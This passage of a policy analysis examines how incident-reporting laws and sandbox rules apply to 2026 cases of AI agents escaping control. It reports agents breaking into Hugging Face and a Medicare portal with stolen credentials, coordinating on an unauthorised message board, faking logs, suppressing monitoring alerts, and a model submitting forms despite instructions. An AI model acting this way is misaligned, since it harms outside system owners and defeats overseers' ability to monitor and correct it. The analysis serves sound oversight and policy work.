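None of these is as broad as the voluntary federal definition of a control incident, which covers significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside is harmed. That definition is probably the best starting point for a new law. But "significant" is vague, so a statute should give examples of actions that qualify: entering a system that belongs to someone else, using a credential nobody issued to the agent, disabling or falsifying logs, or copying weights.

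### Whether training, testing and internal use count

Most of the 2026 incidents happened before release, so a duty limited to products on sale would not cover them. California's reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use, which shows that the legislature meant to cover such use. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York and Illinois have the same requirement. These summaries usefully supplement incident reports, but they don't cover dangers the developer never assessed.

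Incidents during training are less clearly covered. The laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past this threshold, but the model itself may not qualify until the run passes it. If an agent escaped halfway through training, the company might therefore not have to report it. Adding "or is being trained" to the definition would fix this.

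The exemption for testing in California's AI law appears only in the deception clause and covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. This is sensible, since testers who set out to make a model lie shouldn't have to report that it lied. Press accounts have made the exemption sound wider. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, for example, says the statute expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so if its agents also deceived the company, the wording does not obviously excuse it from reporting.

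The AI Kill Switch Act excludes everything that happens during structured testing. California's narrower exclusion is the better model, provided that it ends when the agent's actions extend beyond the test. A drafter could exempt behaviour that the testers intended and that stayed inside the sandbox.

### Whether near misses count

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to report near misses, according to an earlier comparison that Schwab and colleagues summarise. The comparison also found that neither law adds up related incidents that are individually too small to report, or lets an authority treat an incident as more serious because its harm would be irreversible.

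Sidhu and colleagues observe that the deception clause is a partial exception because it can make an event reportable before any harm occurs. Mature high-risk industries go much further, systematically collecting near misses to help detect danger. AI has no widely adopted equivalent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, uses a working definition of "incident" that includes events that could have caused harm but did not.

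The 2026 cases support including near misses. If OpenAI had filed a near-miss report in May about the model that used an exposed key, someone might have checked what other research agents could reach before one of them broke into the Medicare portal. The report might equally have gone unread, so it needs a recipient who is obliged to look for patterns.

A workable rule has to specify how to count incidents. According to Schwab and colleagues, UK AISI's July account recorded nineteen unsanctioned events across ten evaluation runs, far fewer than the 122 runs reported elsewhere. Most of these texts don't specify whether nineteen events need nineteen reports, ten or one. One report for each common cause, with a count of events and a list of affected parties, would be easier to use.

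### The deadline and when it starts

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident. A developer could argue that it has not discovered a critical safety incident until its lawyers conclude that the event meets the definition. New York's rule mostly prevents this argument. According to IRMI, which publishes on insurance and risk management, the state's 72-hour period starts either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses reasonable belief alone. When the period starts matters more than how long it is, because an internal investigation can easily take longer than either deadline.

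Even a duty triggered by reasonable belief depends on someone looking for incidents. In one study of generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of all incidents. A statute could start the reporting period when the developer knew or reasonably should have known of the incident. This would cover incidents recorded in old, unread logs, but a court would have to decide how much searching is reasonable. A fixed schedule for reviewing logs would set a clearer standard.

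California's 15-day deadline is too long for an escaped agent. The Hugging Face attack lasted about a week, so a developer could meet that deadline and still report only after the attack had ended. Seventy-two hours seems defensible for a first report if the report can be rough. All three states let developers amend a report when they learn more, and a drafter should keep this provision, since OpenAI wrongly played down the theft of credentials in its first email about Medicare. Requiring corrections would be better than only permitting them, as the present laws do.

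### Who receives the report

California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. New York's go to a new office within its Department of Financial Services, and Illinois requires developers to notify both its emergency management agency and the attorney general. Moran's bill would send reports to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department would have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious ones.

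A single escape could therefore require three or four filings, with different deadlines, while the developer is still trying to contain it. But each state law lets a developer comply by meeting an equivalent or stricter federal standard, once the state has designated one. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also included independent audits.

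In an emergency, the developer has to decide which authority suits the danger, such as a police force or public safety agency, and send it the 24-hour notice. Naming one office, staffed at all hours, to receive the warning and pass it on would save time.

None of the three states' reporting sections requires the developer to tell the victim, which is their most serious omission. Under these rules, OpenAI could have filed a complete report about the Medicare portal with California without telling Services Australia. Data-breach laws don't reliably fill the gap, because they generally put the duty to notify on the organisation that was hacked, which may not know about the breach. A new law should require the developer to notify the owner of any system its agent entered, through a security contact and by the same deadline as the report to government. If the owner is a foreign public body, sending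 a copy to that country's national cybersecurity agency would reduce the risk of another email going to a tip-off inbox.

### What evidence to keep and who investigates

The report can be very short. The states' forms cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. That is enough to alert the states to an incident, but not enough to learn from. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, concludes that California will need to ensure it receives sufficient information about serious incidents.

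Much of that information will be in the developer's own records, but the reporting sections don't require developers to preserve them. Sidhu and colleagues divide what investigators need into technical and organisational context. The technical context includes the agent's actions and any changes to its task or permissions. The organisational context includes the safeguards that were supposed to apply, the assumptions behind them and the record of who approved what. Drafters tend to remember logs but overlook approvals, although the open question in the Hugging Face case is what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June. A statute should require developers to preserve both kinds of record from the moment of reasonable belief. It should also require them to store logs where agents cannot alter them, since OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with theirs.

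A duty to preserve all logs would cover customers' private data from ordinary use, and the records of systems with many cooperating agents may be hard to trace even when they are complete. Limiting the duty to the affected runs and the period before them would largely avoid these problems.

The present laws contain little on investigation. They require the state offices to review developers' reports, but not to send anyone to find out what happened. The outside investigation at OpenAI took place because the company allowed it, and on the company's terms. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A law could instead let the authority appoint the investigator and set the scope, at least where an agent has entered an outside system.

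### What becomes public

Very little of the information in incident reports becomes public. California exempts the reports from its public records law, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, and New York and Illinois have equivalent exemptions. Officials may share reports with other parts of government. Each state must also produce an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, beginning in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

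Anonymised totals work well in a field with thousands of operators, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. A summary with useful detail would often identify the company, and one that protected its identity might contain only the number of incidents. That number could be zero if almost nothing meets the definition of a reportable incident, and readers would be wrong to take this as evidence of safety. It might be better to publish a short factual account of each serious incident once the developer has fixed the flaw, and to withhold the technical details for longer.

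### Testing the definitions on three incidents

The Hugging Face breach, the Medicare break-in and the visa forms are a good test of the definitions because they range from a sustained attack to a nuisance. The table assumes that each definition was in force and covered the developer, though SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in effect at the time.

| Definition | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Visa forms |
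|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | Officials in California said no; the deception clause makes this arguable | Almost certainly not | No |
| EU "serious incident" | Unclear; depends on the harm to property or rights | Probably not | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Plausible under a trigger that needs no harm | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably, as evasion of oversight | Unclear | Probably not |
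| Federal "control incident" (voluntary) | Yes, unless OpenAI could show that its instructions covered the attack | Yes | Probably, if 20 filings on a live government site are "significant" |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. He was plainly right on three of the four clauses. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion.

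The deception clause is harder to apply. OpenAI's agents coordinated on a message board they had no permission to use and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. The evaluation tested hacking, so the exemption for tests of deception doesn't clearly cover it. The clause also requires the behaviour to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The state could argue that cheating on a test is far from killing 50 people. But the statute's list of catastrophic conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and these agents had just done both. Snow also spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings on the logs. A court could rule either way, and if a court has to interpret the law's most relevant clause, the law will not produce reports within 15 days.

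GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach. The notification doesn't show that OpenAI was required to report it. It is unclear whether the theft of credentials and internal data counts as serious harm to property or, if personal data was exposed, as a breach of rights.

The Medicare agent injured nobody and, as far as is known, did not hide its actions from OpenAI, so the state definition does not cover the incident. The EU definition comes a little closer to covering it, but the portal's statistics were a minor service and the harm was reversible. Moran's bill might cover it, depending on whether breaking into someone else's system counts as evading oversight or bypassing a safeguard. Explicitly making unauthorised access reportable would remove the doubt.

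The visa forms are the best argument against reporting everything, because the department processed none of them. But the test did reach a live government site, and the same defect could matter a great deal on a site that transfers money. The incident fits in a periodic log of minor incidents and near misses.

If the duty had applied, these would have been the last possible reporting dates, counting from the latest date by which the developer is known to have noticed:

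| Deadline | Hugging Face (by 21 July) | Medicare (by 12 August) | Visa forms (by 30 September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 24 July | 15 August | 3 October |
| 7 days | 28 July | 19 August | 7 October |
| 15 days | 5 August | 27 August | 15 October |

OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. A deadline would have changed little unless its staff had reasonable grounds for belief earlier, which is possible given the warning signs in May and June. In the Medicare case, the email of 10 September came two weeks after even the 15-day deadline. This is the only one of the three cases in which a clear duty would almost certainly have brought the news sooner, and the current definitions very probably don't cover it.

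### GovAI's recommendations and the case against a broad trigger

The fullest reform proposal is GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara from September 2026. It observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from outside researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It recommends that policymakers:

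1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable attribution, so that people can tell whose agent did something;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbours (protection from some penalties) to encourage early and candid reports;
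7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and see that the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

The recommendations on near misses and on pre-release incidents would have made the most difference in 2026. Attribution also matters, though it is easy to overlook. Hugging Face spent days defending itself against an attacker it could not identify, and a victim can't complain to the right company without knowing which one it is. Safe harbours have been under discussion for longer. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed them because developers are reluctant to disclose anything that adds to their legal exposure.

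California's officials have defended a narrow trigger. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Officials have reason to worry about volume, because an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss a serious one. Sidhu and colleagues point out that developers' own staff already struggle to sort through the alerts their monitoring produces. But the numbers so far are small; Anthropic's review of its old evaluation runs found only three incidents. A duty to report near misses would produce many more reports, which is a good reason to let developers submit near misses in batches and keep individual, urgent reports for control incidents that reach an outside system or involve weights or falsified logs.

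The cost of reporting is a weaker objection for companies of this size, though a 72-hour deadline does fall when the engineers who understand the problem are busiest. The first report should therefore require only a date, a paragraph about the incident and a contact number, which take an hour to write. The company can send its analysis later.

The worry about disclosing weaknesses is more serious, because a prompt report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed, and a government office that collects such reports becomes an attractive target for hackers. Exempting the reports from public records laws keeps them from journalists and competitors but doesn't stop a break-in. California requires its office to guard reports about internal use and restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and a broader law should extend this to every report. It should also let developers leave out technical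 details that would help an attacker until the flaw is fixed, and it should not make them send copies to several offices. The owner of a compromised system should still get the details, since they need them most.

Critics and defenders of SB 53 agree that its reporting trigger will need to change. Governor Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", and OpenAI, which opposed California's earlier and stronger bill, has called for SB 53 to be strengthened. California relies on recommendations to its legislature to update the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, whereas New York has given its new office the power to make rules. If that power extends to the list of reportable events, New York could respond to a new kind of incident in months, without waiting for another bill.

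## Getting developers to report, and what reports achieve

Even with a clear definition and a short deadline, an incident goes unreported if the developer never sees it, decides that it was too minor to count, or keeps it quiet. These failures need different remedies, because a heavy fine can't make a company report something it doesn't know about, and better monitoring may only give a secretive company more to hide. Much of the new evidence comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, and no court has tested the state's claims. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replies that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

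### Incidents the developer does not notice

The obvious remedy for the long detection delays of 2026 is a legal duty to monitor. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the break-in at the Medicare portal, but probably not the false tip to the Philadelphia police or the visa forms, where the models used pages open to anyone. A duty to watch for any contact with an outside system that the task didn't require would cover all of these cases.

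Monitoring can greatly shorten the delay. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during a training run on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. California says the company detected this within minutes. OpenAI had taken up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach. But the September run allegedly continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened, so the duty should also require someone on call who can stop a run.

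Agents may also interfere with the monitor. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Keeping logs out of the agents' reach and reviewing them on a schedule would help if reviewers know what to look for. Anthropic's July review focused on cybersecurity evaluations and missed the tip that a model had sent to the Philadelphia police that month in a different kind of test.

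Outsiders can notice problems that the developer misses, but they may not tell a regulator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites a European poll in which consumers who had problems with a product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency only 10%. Developers therefore need staff to handle complaints from outsiders, and a duty to pass serious ones to the regulator. Extra reporting channels seem to help. One study estimated that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) receives reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, mostly through one central system but also through at least ten others.

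Developers could help victims identify the right company by attaching an identifier to their agents' web requests or publishing the network addresses the agents use. This would work well for an agent that fills in a government form but badly for a break-in, because an agent that takes over someone else's machine can send its traffic from there. OpenAI's agents passed through an external "launchpad" before they entered Hugging Face, so an identifier on OpenAI's own connections might not have reached the victim.

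### Incidents the developer classes as minor

California alleges that one of OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face attack came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged a search for vulnerabilities inside the test environment. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) relays the allegation from NBC News. The company took the activity for part of the evaluation and let it continue. It repaired the infrastructure after an outage on 4 July, and it restarted the tests three days later. By 9 July, agents were back on the internet.

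The mistake is easy to understand, since hacking looks normal during a hacking test. OpenAI did have a procedure. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company describes formal response plans with escalation thresholds and staff on call. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found no information about a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind. A written plan helps, but someone still has to decide that an alert crosses the threshold, and the people running a test have a reason to let it finish.

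A law could require someone outside the testing team to approve each "minor" classification and record the reason. Outside auditors could then review a random sample of these decisions. Suppose a developer classed 1,000 events as minor and was wrong about 20 of them. An auditor who reviews 50 has roughly a two in three chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. If the developer was wrong about only one, the chance is 5%. Sampling can therefore reveal a habit of classing serious events as minor, but it will usually miss a single bad decision.

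Developers can also play down related events by judging them one at a time, which SB 53 allows. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that EU rules require financial firms to aggregate computer incidents that share a root cause. The paper's own scheme groups incidents by technical, capability or contextual cause. Applied to the OpenAI cases, it might have linked the exposed key in May with the Medicare break-in in June.

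Grouping is only a partial answer. When Gomez and colleagues applied their scheme to ten incidents, a case of misalignment in an autonomous agent produced only an "alert", the middle of three outcomes. The scheme is meant to decide when countries should coordinate, so a national regulator might reasonably set a lower threshold. The researchers also chose the ten incidents themselves, so the exercise is useful but does little to validate the scheme.

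Companies will also exploit vagueness in a statute. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, was unclear about which defect documents it wanted, manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problem it had disputed. Companies exploit exemptions too. Some American states excused companies from reporting breaches of encrypted data, and companies then stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari that found 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches in states that closed this loophole. Companies could easily exploit an exemption for "testing" in an AI law in the same way.

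### What a fine has to outweigh

Deliberate concealment is harder to establish. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. As IBTimes UK notes, however, the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and OpenAI may have had no legal duty to publish the rest. The two totals may also count incidents differently, since OpenAI has elsewhere treated 27 altered task summaries as one incident. The gap does show that a state with subpoena power learned of many more events than the public had, even though the state complains that OpenAI sent mostly public material and redacted messages.

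A company that cares only about money will conceal an incident whenever disclosure would cost more than the fine for hiding it multiplied by the chance of being found out. Suppose, for illustration, that disclosure costs $20 million in lost customers, legal fees and delay. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the fine must exceed $40 million to deter concealment. If the chance is only 10%, it must exceed $200 million.

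| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of discovery needed to outweigh $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None is high enough |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None is high enough |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Just over 3% for a company with a turnover of $20 billion |

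The American fines are far too small. According to the National Law Review, California's fines apply only to large developers, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect them. The EU's maximum fine is more than $40 million for companies with turnover above about $1.3 billion, but a regulator that usually fined companies a tenth of the maximum would deter them a tenth as much.

The formula overstates the fine needed in one respect, because a company that gets caught also suffers the bad publicity it was trying to avoid. If discovery brings the same $20 million loss on top of the fine, then at a 50% chance of discovery any fine above $20 million is enough. California's $1 million fine would still be enough only if the chance of discovery were above 95%. The formula also understates the fine needed, because the state has to convince a court that the incident was reportable. If the chance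 of that is also 50%, the original $40 million becomes $80 million. This is a real obstacle, since California's officials concluded that even the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law.

Fining each violation separately deters developers from hiding incidents less than it appears to. A developer that hid 40 incidents might face $40 million in fines in California, but it would also have avoided the consequences of disclosing all 40.

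California brought the lawsuit under its public nuisance and unfair competition laws, and it seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant rather than SB 53's fines. The larger threat is that a judge could order OpenAI to change how it works and, Boone reports, to give up profits from the practices at issue.

Suspending a company's permits can hurt it more than a fine, as happened with Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car subsidiary. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, and the company left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within about three weeks of the crash. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million almost a year later, and General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business in 2024. Frontier developers need no permit to train a model, so a regulator has nothing comparable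 to suspend. The closest equivalent would be a power to halt a developer's riskiest tests after it conceals an incident.

### Whistleblowers

In the formula, doubling the chance of discovery deters as much as doubling the fine. Employees are most likely to know what a company has hidden. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report serious dangers, and lets those employees sue. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Once an employee shows that a violation is more likely than not, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, and a court may order it to pay the employee's legal fees.

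These terms are strong, but they protect few people. SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor may not qualify, nor may an engineer who maintains the training servers and happens to see an agent using a stolen key. The act also protects a narrow range of disclosures, mainly those about catastrophic risk or breaches of the act. Drafters should protect anyone who works on or around the models and reports a control incident in good faith.

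New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The state's general employment law may provide some of that protection.

Formal protection may not be enough to get employees to report. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the Attorney General's office has publicly asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, which suggests it thinks insiders have information it hasn't received. Wei and Heim find that people fear being identified even when reports are anonymous. That fear is reasonable in a team of ten, where colleagues could guess who had seen a particular log.

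Paying informants might overcome some of this reluctance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30% of what it collects in larger cases. California's low fines would also weaken this remedy, because 30% of the maximum fine is $300,000 per violation, which is probably not much to someone risking a career at a frontier developer.

### Candid reports and later lawsuits

California built its case against OpenAI partly from the company's own disclosures, NPR reports. These disclosures include a research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Company lawyers will notice that a developer would have given the state less to quote if it had searched its logs less thoroughly and published less.

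Other industries have the same problem. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from disclosure in lawsuits. Companies that fear litigation may also keep fewer records, which is worse than a missing report because investigators can't find what was never recorded.

The usual way to ease developers' fear of punishment for reporting is a safe harbour, and the FAA's version shows how to limit one. Pilots and other aviation workers can send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System and doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA can still punish a violation it learns about in another way, but will generally waive the penalty if the violation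 was inadvertent and the person reported it within ten days.

For frontier AI, a safe harbour could prevent a developer's timely and truthful report from being used as evidence against it, and reduce or cancel regulatory fines for the incident. Investigators should still have access to the underlying logs, and victims should still be able to claim compensation. The developer should lose the protection if it reports late, lies, or has reported the same flaw before without fixing it. Without that last condition, a company could keep running careless tests and stay protected by reporting each escape.

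A safe harbour lowers C, the cost of disclosure. If it cut C from $20 million to $5 million, the fine needed at a 50% chance of discovery would fall from $40 million to $10 million, which is still ten times California's maximum. With a $1 million fine, a purely self-interested company would prefer disclosure only if it cost less than $500,000, and no legal protection can stop customers from leaving. California also can't bind federal prosecutors or foreign governments, so Australia would still have had its own claims over the Medicare portal, whatever California had promised.

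The strongest objection to immunity is that it rewards companies for harming strangers. California argues that the public shouldn't bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments, and a broad safe harbour would shift some of that cost back onto the public. Wei and Heim observe that few reporting systems succeed at both learning and punishment, because the two goals need opposite designs. Separate channels seem the best compromise. Companies could report near misses in confidence to a body with no power to punish. They would report incidents that reach an outside system to the regulator, which would reduce fines for candour but not waive them.

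### Whether reporting reduces harm

When California passed SB 53, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that developers would have to prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The risks look less hypothetical after 2026, but reports may still not prevent harm. Frontier AI's track record is too short to settle this, so the evidence has to come from other fields.

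The most common example is aviation, where NASA's reporting system has received more than two million reports since the 1970s and revealed hazards that no other source had. This is good evidence that people will report when they feel safe doing so, but weaker evidence that the reports made flying safer, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades.

American railroads tried to copy the scheme, again with NASA administering it, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part. AI developers may behave more like the railroads. Wei and Heim note that developers compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical details, and employ almost no unionised staff, whereas unions help to run some of the FAA's other programmes. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so if one or two refused, a large share of the industry would be missing.

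The nine industries Wei and Heim studied, which range from nuclear power to pesticides, mostly require reports only for severe harm and leave the rest to voluntary reporting. Mandatory reporting can supply most of the information. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database come from manufacturers that have to file them. But in one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so a system that collected only the serious cases would have missed most of the chances to learn. Wei and Heim report a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. They do not fully compare costs and benefits, and they leave open whether some other policy would do more good.

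The best measurements come from data-breach laws, because American states adopted them at different times and researchers could compare states with and without them. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used consumer reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It estimated that laws requiring companies to notify affected people cut identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%. Kesari later found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by 10.1%, possibly by deterring careless practices.

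These effects are worthwhile but modest, and they may not carry over to AI incident reporting. People who learn that a thief has their card number can cancel the card, but a confidential report to an emergency services office doesn't give victims a chance to protect themselves. This is another reason to require developers to notify the owners of affected systems. The deterrent effect that Kesari suggests might carry over better if the fines were larger. Neither study provides evidence about rare catastrophes such as a catastrophic loss of control, which, unlike identity theft, doesn't happen often enough to measure.

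Crash reporting for automated vehicles is the closest parallel in technology to AI incident reporting. Since 2021 NHTSA has ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. Reports of serious crashes were originally due within one day, but the agency extended the deadline to five days in 2025. The order gave the regulator information it would otherwise have had to find in the news or in complaints. But its effect on safety is hard to separate from that of software improvements, because it applied to the whole country at once and left no states without it for comparison.

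### Why a count of incidents cannot show a trend

NHTSA's first results also show how reports can mislead. Over about ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, 273 of which involved Teslas. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and because they send crash data to the company automatically, it knew about crashes that other manufacturers could have missed. The agency warned against using the totals to compare companies.

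Santoro (2026) explains in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a count of harms means little without a denominator, the number of opportunities for harm. He considers automated vehicles the one area of AI where this problem largely does not exist, because regulators can calculate crashes per million miles. That is true of robotaxi fleets whose operators publish their mileage, but NHTSA's order requires companies to report crashes and not miles, so the mileage has to come from another source.

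For frontier developers, the natural denominator is the number of agent runs. If a developer reports 20 control incidents in a year with one million runs and 40 in the next year with four million, the count has doubled but the rate has fallen from 20 per million to 10. The count would also double if the number of runs stayed the same and the developer's monitors caught half of all incidents instead of a quarter, even though the agents behaved exactly as before. A regulator who saw only the count could not distinguish either case from a real deterioration in the agents' behavior.

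California's first annual summary, due in January 2027, will have this weakness if it gives only the number of incidents. The state could ask each developer for its total number of runs, with at least a breakdown by whether they had internet access. Developers already have some of this data, as Anthropic showed when it counted the evaluation runs in its July review. They may object that the totals reveal how much research they are doing, but they could report them to the state confidentially, and the state could publish broad ranges.

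The number of runs is an imperfect measure of exposure, because one run may last two minutes and another several days, and the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents working together. Hours of agent activity with network access would be a better measure, though harder to standardise. The regulator also needs to know how much the monitors miss. Developers could test this by staging harmless breaches without telling the people on duty and reporting the share that were caught, although real agents that try to hide would be harder to catch.

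With both numbers, a regulator could act on a change in the rate without waiting for a disaster. Gomez and colleagues recommend something similar for continuing harms, citing financial firms that track fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The tolerance for agents entering other people's systems should presumably be close to zero. For lesser breaches, such as an agent ignoring an instruction inside its own sandbox, a sudden rise in incidents per million runs after a new model is introduced would be a good reason to look closer.

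## Drafting rules on sandboxes, network access and credentials

Isolation rules are meant to keep an agent inside its sandbox and limit the damage if it gets out, whereas incident reports help only after it has escaped. The best starting text for such a rule is the set of ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. CyberScoop, as quoted by The Vanguard, describes them as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during AI tests. They are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, which would matter if a victim sued.

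Turning the practices into law means dealing with their qualifiers as well as replacing "should" with "must". For example, the agencies want developers to use single-use infrastructure "where possible", and under voluntary guidance the developer decides what is possible. A statute would have to drop that qualifier or let a regulator decide what is possible.

The drafter also has to choose between requiring a specific measure, such as sending all network traffic through one gateway, and requiring a result, such as an agent being unable to contact any system its task doesn't involve. An inspector can easily check a specific measure, but it may be out of date in two years, and a developer can comply and still be insecure. A required result stays relevant for longer but is much harder to check before something goes wrong.

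The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, lists security measures but lets a developer use an alternative if it explains how the alternative achieves the same objective. This compromise seems the best default for isolation rules too, with stricter treatment for the few measures that every developer can adopt.

### Access limited to the task

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had far more access than it needed. The agencies apply the principle of least privilege, under which an agent can access only the information, systems and tools its task requires. They also want developers to define each agent's security boundary and scope of action.

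A binding rule should say that an instruction in a prompt does not count as a limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted forms despite an instruction not to. A browser tool that cannot submit forms would count as a limit, because it would have prevented this.

Limiting each agent to the tools it needs mostly takes staff time, because someone has to work out the needs of thousands of different training tasks. Developers can reduce this work by grouping similar tasks, and the agencies accept one risk assessment for several runs. The limits can also make a test of dangerous abilities falsely reassuring, because an agent without the right tool may fail a task it could otherwise have done. No legislature can list the right tools for every task, so a rule that requires a result works best here, along with a fixed duty to write down the permitted scope before the run starts.

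### Environments that last for one run

Files, messages and background programs that one agent leaves behind can affect the next agent to use the same machine. The agencies use "persistence" to mean anything that lets an agent's activity continue or resume later. Building a new environment for each run and destroying it afterwards removes most of these leftovers.

Keeping environments apart only between runs would not have been enough at OpenAI, where agents in separate sandboxes shared a message board. The rule therefore has to require developers to keep environments apart during runs too. If a task needs several agents to cooperate, the developer can give them a channel that it monitors.

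If rebuilding the environment takes 30 seconds, it adds 5% to a ten-minute run and 25% to a two-minute one. Tasks that last for days need to keep their files until they finish, so "one run" should mean one task, not one working session. Destroying an environment can also destroy evidence, so the developer should have to save a copy first if a monitor has flagged the run. With those adjustments, a fixed requirement works well because an inspector can see whether machines are being reused.

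### A network allowlist behind a monitored gateway

Many computers can contact any internet address unless something blocks them. An allowlist reverses that default by blocking every address not on the list, and a gateway checks and records the traffic the list permits. The default matters most when people make mistakes. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left a connection open. If the sandbox had started with an empty allowlist, the same misunderstanding would have left it with no connection, and at worst a test would have failed.

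An allowlist controls which sites an agent can reach but not what it does there. The Medicare statistics site could reasonably be on the list for a question about Australian spending on medicines. The gateway also needs to restrict the kinds of request an agent can make, so that a research agent can read a page but not send a form, a file or a command. That restriction would probably have stopped the visa applications and the false police tip.

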